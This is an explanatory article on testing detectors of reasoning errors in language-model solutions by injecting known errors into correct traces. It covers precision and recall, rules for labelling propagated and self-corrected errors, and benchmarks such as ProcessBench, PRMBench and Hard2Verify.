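# Validating detectors of reasoning errors against injected errors, and why precision falls as recall rises

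## What an error detector is and how it is scored

Large language models solve many problems by writing out a series of short steps followed by an answer. An error detector is a system that reads these steps and flags the ones that look wrong. Developers use detectors to train models and to choose among several solutions to one problem, and readers use them to find steps to recheck. Detectors also make mistakes, so evaluators must test them before anyone relies on them. They run the detector on reasoning whose wrong steps they already know, very often because they inserted the errors themselves, and count how many of those steps it flags.

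An error detector is scored mainly on recall, the share of wrong steps that it flags, and precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Raising recall tends to lower precision, and reporting only one of them can make a poor detector look good.

### Why anyone checks the steps

Comparing the final answer with the known one takes less work than checking the reasoning, and for many purposes it is enough. But wrong reasoning can still produce a right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64, for example, gives the correct answer, 1/4. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate one of six ways in which models reach correct answers unsoundly. The six include the "miracle step" of the title, in which the correct expression appears without derivation after several lines that lead nowhere.

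How often a solution with a correct final answer contains a wrong step depends heavily on how hard the problem is. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level mathematics read 3,400 solutions by open models of the day. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest olympiad-level set.

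Those models are old now. Mang and colleagues tested stronger ones and found unsound solutions in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, but they had picked the 32 questions because a small model had only ever got them right by bad reasoning, so the rates don't apply to ordinary problems. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, provides better evidence on recent models. Its current version covers eleven models, most of them from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score almost the same on final answers, at 0.987 and 0.988, but a program that recomputes the arithmetic shown on the page flagged a slip in 14.3% of Sonnet's correct answers and 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Checking only the final answers would have missed this difference. Some of the slips may be trivial, since the program counts a wrongly rounded figure as an error, and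 Sonnet also showed more calculations per response.

A solution with a wrong final answer can also contain correct reasoning. In the same study, wrong solutions from the four weakest models contained 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate quantities, while chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. Marking such a solution "wrong" discards most of the information that a reader or a training procedure could use.

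### The kinds of detector

A process reward model is trained to score each reasoning step for correctness. Some versions, such as the one in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), instead read the solution up to a given step and output the probability that an error has occurred by then. Both kinds output a number, so someone has to choose a threshold, the level of suspicion above which a step is flagged.

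A critic is a general language model prompted to look for errors. It needs no special training and can explain why it flagged a step. When the same model wrote the solution, the critic is called a self-monitor. This is the most convenient arrangement, but whatever led the model to write a bad step may also lead it to accept that step on review.

The last kind, the deterministic checker, is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. One example is the arithmetic check in *EngTrace*. A domain expert ruled on 189 of its flags and confirmed 171, a precision of 0.905. But such a program can check only what it can parse and recompute. When Gull and colleagues inserted 60 misstated rules into the reasoning behind correct answers, their deterministic checks flagged none. Even with a language model judging the remaining steps, the two checks together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts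 had marked in the reasoning behind correct answers.

Real systems often mix these. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses a language model to translate each step into formal logic, passes the result to a logic solver, and checks factual claims against web searches. The system flags a step if the search finds conflicting evidence or no evidence. They chose this rule to maximise recall, and they leave the user to dismiss the false alarms.

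An error detector takes a list of reasoning steps and returns the ones it flags as errors. How it does this hardly matters for scoring, so *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) treats critics, symbolic checkers and process reward models as interchangeable.

Error detection has to be tested directly, because a model that solves problems well may not be good at finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that, in the 2024 models it studied, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly correlated with whether it could locate the first error in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving mathematics, located 45% of first errors in solutions to grade-school problems, but only 30% when it was also given the reference solution. GPT-4o improved from 54% to 64%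 with the same help.

### A trace with a known error

A trace is the written reasoning that a model produces for one problem. Evaluators divide it into steps, but there is no natural unit for a step. Chen and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, while von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, split the trace at blank lines. Dividing a trace more finely spreads the same mistake over more steps, which changes the share of steps that are wrong, called the base rate (π).

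The ground truth is the set of labels, marking which steps are wrong, that the evaluator takes as correct. One way to get these labels is to collect natural errors, which the model made by itself, and pay people to find them. This is slow. Zheng and colleagues needed three experts to agree on each solution, allowed up to five to label it, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions. The other way is to add an error to a correct trace. Whoever adds this injected error already knows which step is wrong, so nobody has to search for it.

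In one example problem, a bakery fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and 2 trays with 6 rolls each, then sells 25 rolls, and the solver must find how many are left. An evaluator alters the third step of the solution.

| Step | Clean control | Edited copy | Ground truth for the edited copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 8 = 48 rolls | 6 × 8 = 48 rolls | correct |
| 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 rolls | 2 × 6 = 12 rolls | correct |
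| 3 | 48 + 12 = 60 rolls | 48 + 12 = 66 rolls | wrong (injected) |
| 4 | 60 − 25 = 35 rolls left | 66 − 25 = 41 rolls left | depends on the labelling rule |

Evaluators also run the detector on the unedited copy, called the clean control, because a flag on step 3 means little if the detector also flags step 3 when it is correct. In the edited copy, the subtraction in step 4 is valid, and its result is wrong only because it relies on step 3. Evaluators need a rule for this kind of error, called a propagated error.

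The final answer cannot replace these labels. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning on grade-school problems and had models continue from there. In 55% to 78% of cases, the DeepSeek-R1 models they tested left the error uncorrected in the trace but still gave the correct answer.

### Counting hits and false alarms

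Every step is either wrong or correct, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, which gives four cells. Throughout, "positive" refers to a wrong step. (Mang and colleagues use "false positive" for something else, a solution with a right answer and bad reasoning.) Suppose a trace has 10 steps, 2 of them wrong, and the detector flags 4 steps, with both wrong ones among them:

| | Step is wrong | Step is correct |
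|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 true positives | 2 false positives |
| Not flagged | 0 false negatives | 6 true negatives |

Precision P reads along the top row: 2 of the 4 flags are right, so P = 0.50. Recall R reads down the left column: the detector flagged 2 of the 2 wrong steps, so R = 1.00. The false-positive rate F reads down the right column and is the share of correct steps that the detector flags by mistake, here 2 of 8, or 0.25. People often want a single figure, and the usual one is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

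F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.50 × 1.00) / 1.50 = 0.67

A detector that flags all ten steps without reading them also has a recall of 1.00, but its precision drops to 2 in 10, or 0.20, and F rises to 1.00. Its F1 is 0.33, which is poor but still well above zero for a system that does no checking. Plain accuracy, the share of steps judged correctly, doesn't distinguish the first detector from one that never flags anything, because both get 8 of the 10 steps right.

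The "F1" that Zheng and colleagues report for *ProcessBench* is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so it can't be compared with an F1 calculated from precision and recall.

### Where the practice came from

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. The errors in these traces occurred naturally. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each trace. They needed no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the labelling for the fifth task, closing nested brackets. The researchers then asked five language models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none.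 GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% accuracy.

They also showed that knowing the location of the first mistake helps a model correct its answer. When PaLM 2 was told where that mistake was, it could redo the step and continue from there, which corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Redoing a random step instead corrected 5% to 22%.

The original benchmark's main finding, that language models cannot find reasoning errors, no longer holds. When von Recum and colleagues reran the benchmark with models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o3 scored between 64.3% and 92.0% depending on the task, while GPT-4 scored between 17.1% and 62.3% in the same comparison. Benchmarks with injected errors came soon after the original. Zheng and colleagues list MathCheck-GSM, which has 516 synthetic cases, among the predecessors of their own work. PRMBench followed in 2025, and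 *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes its errors as ranging from redundant steps to missing conditions.

In their 2023 paper, Tyen and colleagues prompted their detectors in three ways: with one question about the whole trace, with one question per step, and with a request for a written examination of every step. Accuracy on traces without mistakes fell considerably as the checking grew more elaborate. They guessed that each extra call to the model was another chance to find fault.

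They also used the flags to predict whether a trace's final answer was wrong. Because 85% of the traces ended in a wrong answer, a detector that flags every trace gets an F1 of 0.92 on the wrong ones and 0 on the right ones, for an average of 78 out of 100 when each is weighted by how common it is. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 77.79 on the bracket-closing traces when it examined every step in writing. On the same task with the same kind of prompt, its accuracy at naming the first wrong step was 1.86%. Most likely, it found fault with nearly every trace but almost never identified the first wrong step.

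Over-flagging also occurs outside reasoning traces. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test on financial documents, GPT-4o had high recall but low precision because it flagged too readily. In one sentence about a company's first-quarter report for 2025, it marked "2025" as an illegal date. Recall alone can't distinguish a skilled detector from one that flags nearly everything. In the ten-step example, the detector that flagged four steps and the one that flagged all ten both have a recall of 1.00.

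## Choosing the errors and the rule for labelling steps

Precision and recall compare a detector's flags with the ground truth, so changing the labels changes the scores even if the flags stay the same. Before running a detector, an evaluator therefore has to choose between natural and injected errors, and then decide which steps of a faulty trace to label as wrong. The labelling rule alone can move precision from 0.20 to 1.00 for the same set of flags.

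### Benchmarks of natural errors

Natural errors are the ones a detector will meet in use, but experts have to find them first.

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from four public collections. GSM8K supplied 400 of the 3,400 cases, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH supplied 1,000 each. Half of the solutions in each subset had a correct final answer. The models broke their text into paragraphs in very different ways, so another model divided each solution again, aiming at one logical step per paragraph. Experts then marked the earliest wrong step or reported that there was none. They had the reference solution, because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated over olympiad problems without it. They found errors in 2,221 solutions, often within the first few steps.

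Those labels stop at the first error. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labelled every step. The 80 problems come from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions. Open-ended problems make up 78.5% of the samples, so there is often no short answer to check against a key. Labelling the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or over 15 minutes per step, including reviews. The mathematicians marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong.

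Pandit and colleagues ran 29 detectors on these solutions. The weak ones marked nearly every step as correct. The paper counts correct steps as positive, so the falling true negative rate it reports is falling recall on wrong steps. The two summary scores given for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B imply that it flagged about 10% of the wrong steps and under 2% of the correct ones. Its precision is about 0.82, which would look respectable without the recall figure.

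A detector that does well on one set of natural errors may do badly on another. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* at identifying the first wrong step, but only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, solutions written by stronger models, and a stricter standard for a correct step, any of which could have contributed to the drop.

### How far experts agree

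A published benchmark shows one label per step or per trace, which hides how much the experts disagreed. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They used 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. In a pilot study on other questions from the same source, six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions.

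| What the annotators judged | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the trace contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first wrong one, within one step | 0.643 |
| Which step is the first wrong one, exactly | 0.434 |

These shares come from 18 traces and aren't corrected for chance, so the third decimal isn't meaningful, but the gap between 0.859 and 0.434 is still large. Annotators usually agreed on whether something was wrong but often disagreed about where it first went wrong. A detector as good as one of these annotators would match another annotator's choice of step less than half the time.

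More readers and discussion helped only partly. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the traces, while two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, debated the labels for all the traces. When both the physicists and the models named a first wrong step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps picked at random. The lead author then settled the disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label.

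Counting a flag as correct when it falls within one step of the label makes lucky hits more likely, though the allowance seems fair. For the eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested as detectors, it raised the share of correctly located errors by 0.111 when the models had no reference answer. Placing the same flags at random would have raised the share by 0.136.

The expert annotations in *ProcessBench* show the same pattern. The first three experts all agreed on 95.9% of the GSM8K solutions labelled error-free, but on only 66.7% of the faulty ones and 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. These figures overstate agreement, because Zheng and colleagues had already discarded the solutions on which no three experts could agree.

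Discarding disputed cases can make an agreement figure nearly meaningless. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a benchmark of failures by AI agents, reports a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect) of 0.91 for the critical wrong step on one of its subsets. But the benchmark keeps only the 86 trajectories on which at least two of three annotators chose the same step, and the kappa was calculated on those 86. *GRACE* (2026) instead favours test traces on which language-model judges disagreed, and its human annotators still reached a kappa of 0.82 over 2,044 steps. However, they had the easier task of judging whether each step was faithful to a source text in front of them.

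### Do injected errors resemble natural ones?

Injected errors avoid most of this dispute, and the evaluator controls their type and number. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested how well people find errors in traces presented in different formats. Natural errors are hard to keep comparable across formats, so the researchers took nine problems that the models had solved correctly, put exactly one error into each trace they edited, and checked every one by hand.

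Pandit and colleagues object to this practice in PRMBench. A language model inserted the benchmark's errors into fully correct solutions from PRM800K, an older collection of solutions with human step labels. People wrote some of those solutions, and human and model writing can differ a lot in style and substance. The inserted errors may also not represent the ones models make. Yeadon and colleagues give the same reason for using only natural errors, and *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) had already argued that benchmarks should draw out errors similar to those in real applications.

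*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) provides a small test of whether injected errors represent natural ones. Its main experiments inserted calculation errors into correct reasoning. The researchers then collected 74 faulty traces that GPT-4 had produced on its own, and found that 7 contained a calculation error that carried forward as the inserted ones did. They reasonably took this as preliminary evidence that such errors occur naturally, but about nine in ten of the natural failures did not contain an error of this kind.

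*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a much closer match, on multiplication. The researchers collected 100 traces in which their model had made a calculation error, and checked whether their injection program generated the same errors. With enough samples (training used about 100,000 wrong steps), it generated nearly all of them. But they had modelled the program on observed errors, and multiplication can go wrong in only a few ways, while a proof can go wrong in far more ways than anyone could list in advance.

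So injected errors suit a narrow question, such as whether a detector notices wrong sums. To estimate what share of a model's own errors the detector would catch, the evaluator needs either natural errors or a comparison like these two on the task in question.

### The first error or every error

After choosing the errors, the evaluator has to label the steps around them. The simplest rule is to label only the first wrong step, as annotators for *MR-GSM8K* (2023) already did. Zheng and colleagues justify this rule by noting that experts can disagree about whether the steps after an error are correct. If a step computes x = 2 where the right value is 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still produce wrong values.

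The drawback is that steps after the first error have no labels. If a detector correctly flags the first error and then flags ten sound steps, the evaluator cannot count those ten as false alarms, and so cannot calculate precision over steps.

Another option is to delete the steps whose labels are disputed. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a trace that simplifies a logical expression and drops a pair of parentheses in step 2. Steps 5 and 7 evaluate the altered expression correctly, so their own correctness is undefined. The researchers therefore cut every faulty trace off after its first wrong step. The remaining labels are clear, so precision over steps is well defined again. However, if the correct traces run to their answers, any trace that stops early must end in an error, and a detector could use this to find errors without checking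 the reasoning.

Scores for finding the first error and scores for finding every error should go in separate tables. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports both for models that check reasoning about sound recordings. The benchmark has 3,872 traces and 23,497 steps, 41% of which are wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini-3-Flash scored 63.5 for locating the first error and 74.8 for judging all steps, while random guessing scored 2.6 and 44.2. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 19.3 and 40.8, so it clearly beat chance on the first task but fell below it on the second.

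### Propagated errors

A rule for labelling every step must cover steps that go wrong only because an earlier one did. Pandit and colleagues label any step derived from a mistake as wrong. School examiners often give credit for sound working on a wrong number, a practice known as "error carried forward", but Pandit and colleagues reject it because a competition proof earns full marks only if all of it is right.

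Zhao and colleagues chose a rule in between, which turns on what a step does with the earlier error:

- A step is locally valid if it follows from what comes just before it and brings in no new unsupported observation or bad inference.
- A locally valid step counts as correct, even after an error, when it only restates or organises the reasoning so far and lends no further support to a wrong conclusion.
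- A later step counts as wrong when it treats the earlier error as fact and builds on it. It may carry the reasoning forward, rule out an answer choice, back up an intermediate conclusion or arrive at a wrong final decision.
- A step that is wrong only for this reason takes the error type of the original mistake wherever possible. If an early step reports a dog bark that is not in the recording, and a later step picks an answer because of the bark, both are errors about which sounds are present.

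The instructions to the two language models that did the first round of labelling add two conditions. A step that corrects, retracts or abandons the earlier error counts as correct. A false statement counts as an error only if it appears in the final answer or a later step leading to the answer relies on it, so a false aside counts as correct.

In the bakery example, the step after the injected error, 66 − 25 = 41, is wrong under both the strict rule and this one, because it calculates a new number from the wrong total of 66. If the step only repeated "so there are 66 rolls so far", Pandit and colleagues would label it wrong and Zhao and colleagues would label it correct.

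A longer trace shows how the choice affects the scores. A library buys 4 boxes of 15 books and 3 boxes of 12. It gives 16 books to a school and puts the rest on new shelves. The shelves hold 10 books and cost £20 each, and delivery costs £15. The solver must find the total cost of the shelves and the number of empty boxes. The mistake is in step 3. Steps 4 to 7 rely on it, but step 8 does not.

| Step | Trace | Rule A: only the source is wrong | Rule B: propagated errors are wrong too | Detector |
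|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 15 = 60 books | correct | correct | |
| 2 | 3 × 12 = 36 books | correct | correct | |
| 3 | 60 + 36 = 106 books | wrong | wrong | flag |
| 4 | 106 − 16 = 90 books left | correct | wrong | flag |
| 5 | 90 ÷ 10 = 9 shelves | correct | wrong | flag |
| 6 | 9 × £20 = £180 | correct | wrong | flag |
| 7 | £180 + £15 = £195 | correct | wrong | flag |
| 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 empty boxes | correct | correct | |

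The detector flags steps 3 to 7, and the evaluator scores those five flags under each rule:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1/8 = 0.125 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Precision | 1/5 = 0.20 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 1/1 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0/3 = 0.00 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Under rule A this detector appears to flag too many steps, but under rule B it is perfect. A detector that flags only step 3 has a precision of 1.00 under both rules, but its recall is 1.00 under rule A and 0.20 under rule B. Which detector is better depends on the use. Someone repairing the solution needs to find step 3, whereas someone who wants to reuse the intermediate results needs to know that all the numbers in steps 3 to 7 are wrong.

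An evaluator can adopt Rule A by default, because the edited step is the only one whose label is known without checking, and it is easy to leave every other step marked correct. It is safer to label the source error and the propagated errors separately, which takes little work when the trace is short, and to calculate precision twice, once counting the propagated errors as errors and once counting them as correct steps.

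### Errors that the trace later corrects

Models trained to reason at length often make a mistake, notice it and go back. Labels that stop at the first error don't train a detector to handle this. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors, all process reward models, on solutions with correct final answers, some free of errors and others containing mistakes that the writer had repaired. The share of solutions accepted as correct was lower for the repaired solutions than for the error-free ones, falling from 0.98 to 0.88 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from 0.93 to 0.59 for Skywork-PRM-7B and from 0.79 to 0.27 for MathShepherd-PRM-7B. Every rejection counted as a failure, even if the detector had flagged a real mistake partway through, so part of the fall may come from the scoring.

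They address this with two labelling rules. They label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying something new ("Error Propagation"), and correct if it fixes the mistake or begins a new, sound approach ("Error Cessation").

Whether the repaired slip itself should count as an error is harder to settle, and benchmark makers disagree. Yeadon and colleagues label the earliest false statement even if the trace later fixes it. They don't count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, but they do count a false statement made along the way. Such exploration caused the most disagreement in their pilot. Under the annotation guideline in *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, a step is an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so earlier wrong hypotheses don't count. The condition Zhao and colleagues gave their model annotators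 also excuses a slip if nothing leading to the answer relies on it.

This choice can affect most of the labels in a long trace. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps of a trace feed into which others. It found that in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from AIME, an American school competition, about 89% of the errors were never used to derive the final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models without reasoning training had low rates of unused errors on the same problems, so the figure does not apply to all models.

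Yeadon and colleagues classified the 24 solutions in which they had found both a correct answer and an error. In eight, the solver had repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch. In seven, the error was in a supplementary claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the answer. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer. Under the reliance condition, the fifteen solutions in the first two groups would probably count as correct, and any flags a detector had raised on them would change from hits to false alarms.

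If the flags are used to predict whether the answer is right, it makes sense to ignore errors that nothing relies on. A reader who wants to know whether each statement in the trace is true needs the stricter labels, which also mark those errors.

### Gaps and redundant steps

Some steps contain no false statement but make a claim without enough support. Pandit and colleagues count such a step as wrong because a proof needs justification, while Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim wrong merely because the trace omits the proof. In one solution from *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but covered only one case. The human annotators marked the step wrong, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B marked it correct. Some of the low recall on that benchmark may therefore come from detectors that look for false statements and accept incomplete arguments.

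The other kind is the redundant step, which is true but adds nothing. Yeadon and colleagues label it correct, whereas *ReasoningLens* (2026) includes "Overthinking" among the five error categories in its 130-example test set. The labelling prompt in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) marks each step separately for valid mathematics, consistency and being an efficient next move, so a circular step can lose the third mark and keep the other two. *CodeTracer* (2026), which covers coding agents, also separates redundancy from error. Its annotators tag redundant and trial-and-error steps only in runs that succeeded.

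For testing an error detector, it is better to tag redundant steps separately from wrong ones. If the ground truth labels both as errors, a detector that looks for false statements will not flag the redundant steps, and its measured recall will fall even if it finds every false statement.

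## Injecting errors into correct reasoning and checking the labels

Injecting an error gives reliable labels only if the original trace was correct and the altered step is actually wrong. Otherwise some labels are wrong, and a detector that judges those cases correctly is scored as mistaken.

### The procedure

The work has seven parts, and evaluators usually do them in roughly this order:

1. Obtain correct traces. Every step must be right, so checking only the final answer isn't enough.
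2. Choose the step to alter.
3. Choose the type of error, such as a wrong sum, a missing condition or an invented fact.
4. Make the edit. A program can change a number, a language model can rewrite a sentence, and an expert can do either by hand.
5. Decide whether the later steps follow the error or keep their original content.
6. Verify the result. The altered step should now be wrong, the other steps should have the right labels, and the wording shouldn't give the edit away.
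7. Keep the clean control, and run the detector on it as well.

### PRMBench

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) applied most of this procedure to mathematics problems. They took solutions from PRM800K that were correct at every step and dropped the low-quality ones. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions to contain errors, using a separate prompt for each error category, and used rules to remove rewrites with the wrong structure. The table gives the average number of steps, the average number of wrong steps, and the average position of the first wrong step.

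| Category | What the trace contains | Cases | Steps | Wrong steps | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | An unnecessary step | 758 | 15.3 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 758 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts established facts | 757 | 13.8 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Step consistency | A conflict between two steps | 758 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
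| Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 757 | 13.3 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence | 757 | 14.2 | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A gap where a necessary condition should be | 756 | 12.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that still looks right | 750 | 13.4 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Multi-solution consistency | No error, only a different correct solution | 165 | 14.1 | 0.0 | none |

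The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. An average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so the base rate of wrong steps is about 0.16. Eight of the categories have almost the same number of cases, which suggests that GPT-4o rewrote the same 750 or so solutions once per category. If so, the benchmark covers far fewer distinct problems than cases, and its scores are less certain than they would be if every case used a different problem.

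Redundant and circular steps make up a little over a quarter of the steps labeled wrong, so a detector that looks only for false statements would have a recall of at most about 0.73.

Most steps after an error are labeled "correct". The first wrong step comes at position 7.8 on average, so if every later step also counted as wrong, a case would have about 6.6 wrong steps rather than 2.1. Some of those later steps may be independent of the error, but anyone who wants to count them all as wrong would have to relabel the cases.

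The 165 multi-solution cases are the only ones without errors, but they are imperfect controls. QwQ wrote them, whereas GPT-4o produced the rest by editing PRM800K solutions, so a detector might treat the two groups differently because of their style.

To check the edits, five volunteers examined 10% of the cases, or about 620. They judged the edit correct and reasonable in over 92% of these cases and found that the text differed from the original in over 98%, so up to 8% of the edits may be faulty in some way. The volunteers judged only the edits, so these figures don't cover the labels on steps that GPT-4o left unchanged. People who attempted the benchmark scored 83.8 out of 100 on PRMScore, its summary measure, while the best of 25 models scored 68.8. People may have fallen short of 100 partly because of faulty labels and partly because of their own mistakes.

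### Where the errors go and how many there are

When the editing model chooses which step to alter, the type of an error can be confounded with its position. In PRMBench, the first overconfident error comes at step 11.4 of 14.2 on average, while the first circular step comes at 4.9 of 10.3. If a detector does better on one type than the other, part of the difference may be due to where the errors occur.

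The position of injected errors can greatly affect how accurately a model labels steps. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) took short logical proofs about invented creatures and negated statements in the first half, in the second half or throughout. They prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to label all the steps of a proof at once. With 100 proofs per condition, it labelled 86% of steps correctly when the errors were in the first half and 68% in each of the other two conditions.

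*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to put each error exactly in the middle of a correct trace. This removes the difference between early and late errors, but a detector trained on such traces could learn to flag the middle step without reading it, so choosing the position at random is safer.

A more elaborate approach is to choose the step by how much depends on it. For *MedPRMBench*, a benchmark of medical reasoning, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first mapped which evidence supports which conclusion and which steps depend on others, then used this map to choose where to inject 14 types of error. They also graded each error for severity. Recall alone counts all errors equally, even though failing to check whether a drug is dangerous for a patient could kill someone and a redundant description only wastes time.

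The evaluator also chooses how many steps to corrupt, which sets the base rate of errors. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues made about half of all statements wrong. In the logical proofs and the explanations of everyday questions, a program negated each statement with a probability of 0.5. In grade-school arithmetic, it shifted numbers by 1, doubled them or halved them so that exactly half of the statements were wrong. A detector that flags every step has a precision of 0.50 on this arithmetic but about 0.16 on PRMBench, so precision can't be compared between the two sets.

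A base rate of one half is plausible for hard problems, since the rate in *Hard2Verify* is close to that. But *Hard2Verify* also counts propagated errors, so many of its wrong steps follow from earlier ones, whereas choosing at random whether to corrupt each statement scatters the errors through the trace.

### Whether later steps follow the error

Scattered errors make a reasoning trace inconsistent. In one arithmetic problem used by Kim and colleagues, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the corrupted solution, the successive results are 17, 12, 10, 9, 1, 18 and 18. The 9 and both 18s count as correct because they match the original solution, although the number of eggs left changes from 10 to 9 with no subtraction. Another trace includes the statements that option B is not salad and that salads do not commonly contain carrots,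 but its final answer is option B, salad.

In the bakery example, if the total becomes 66 but the next step still reads 60 − 25 = 35, a detector can notice the change from 66 to 60 without doing the addition. If the next step becomes 66 − 25 = 41, the steps agree, so the detector has to check the sum. The second version tests the skill the evaluator cares about, but it contains a propagated error that needs a label.

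In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had a larger model insert a wrong answer partway through a trace and make the smallest edits needed to carry it through to the conclusion. Shihab and colleagues excluded invalid edits, and in the ones they validated, the injected error had changed the final answer.

Requiring an injected error to change the final answer ensures that the error matters, but it excludes the many errors that leave the answer unchanged. In experiments by Phan and colleagues, models often left an inserted error uncorrected and still answered correctly. A detector's recall on errors that change the answer may not hold for these other errors. The detector could also use a wrong final answer as a clue that the reasoning contains an error, without checking the steps.

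In *EST-PRM*, the labels also come from the final answer. A program compares it with the known answer and labels the whole trace correct or incorrect. These labels are enough to test whether a trace's score tracks correctness, but not to calculate precision or recall over steps.

### Verifying the edits

Programs can do the simplest checks. Wu and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for relying on self-reported labels or a single round of human review. Their procedure includes an automatic comparison of the original and edited text, which finds edits that changed nothing and edits to steps still labelled as untouched. The comparison can't show whether an altered step is wrong, so experts also review the traces.

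Roytburg and colleagues kept an edited trace only if its length stayed within 15% of the original, it contained no telltale words such as "error" or "incorrect", and its final answer changed coherently. These filters remove clues, but none of them establishes exactly which steps are now wrong. The word filter may also discard traces in which a model rightly calls its own earlier attempt incorrect, which would leave too few examples of self-correction in the test set.

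People have to do the remaining checks. Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 corrupted traces by hand and found that 98% kept the style and formatting of the original. All of the traces they validated reached a wrong answer because of the injected error, but this figure excludes edits they judged invalid, so it doesn't measure how often the editing model succeeds.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, checked their data more carefully than most. A model wrote explanations of moral judgements about pictures, another model screened them for errors, and two people checked every clean trace. The researchers then introduced omissions, contradictions or invented details according to fixed rules. They ran the screening model again to look for the intended error and any others, and two annotators reviewed the results. The intended error was present in 95.8% of cases, an unintended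 second error in 3.3%, and the text remained coherent in 97.5%. Most of the unintended errors were borderline omissions that appeared after an edit meant to create a contradiction.

They then recruited 800 people, showed each of them one trace, and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. The clean controls changed how the answers look:

| Trace | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
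| Clean control | 15.5% |
| Omission | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

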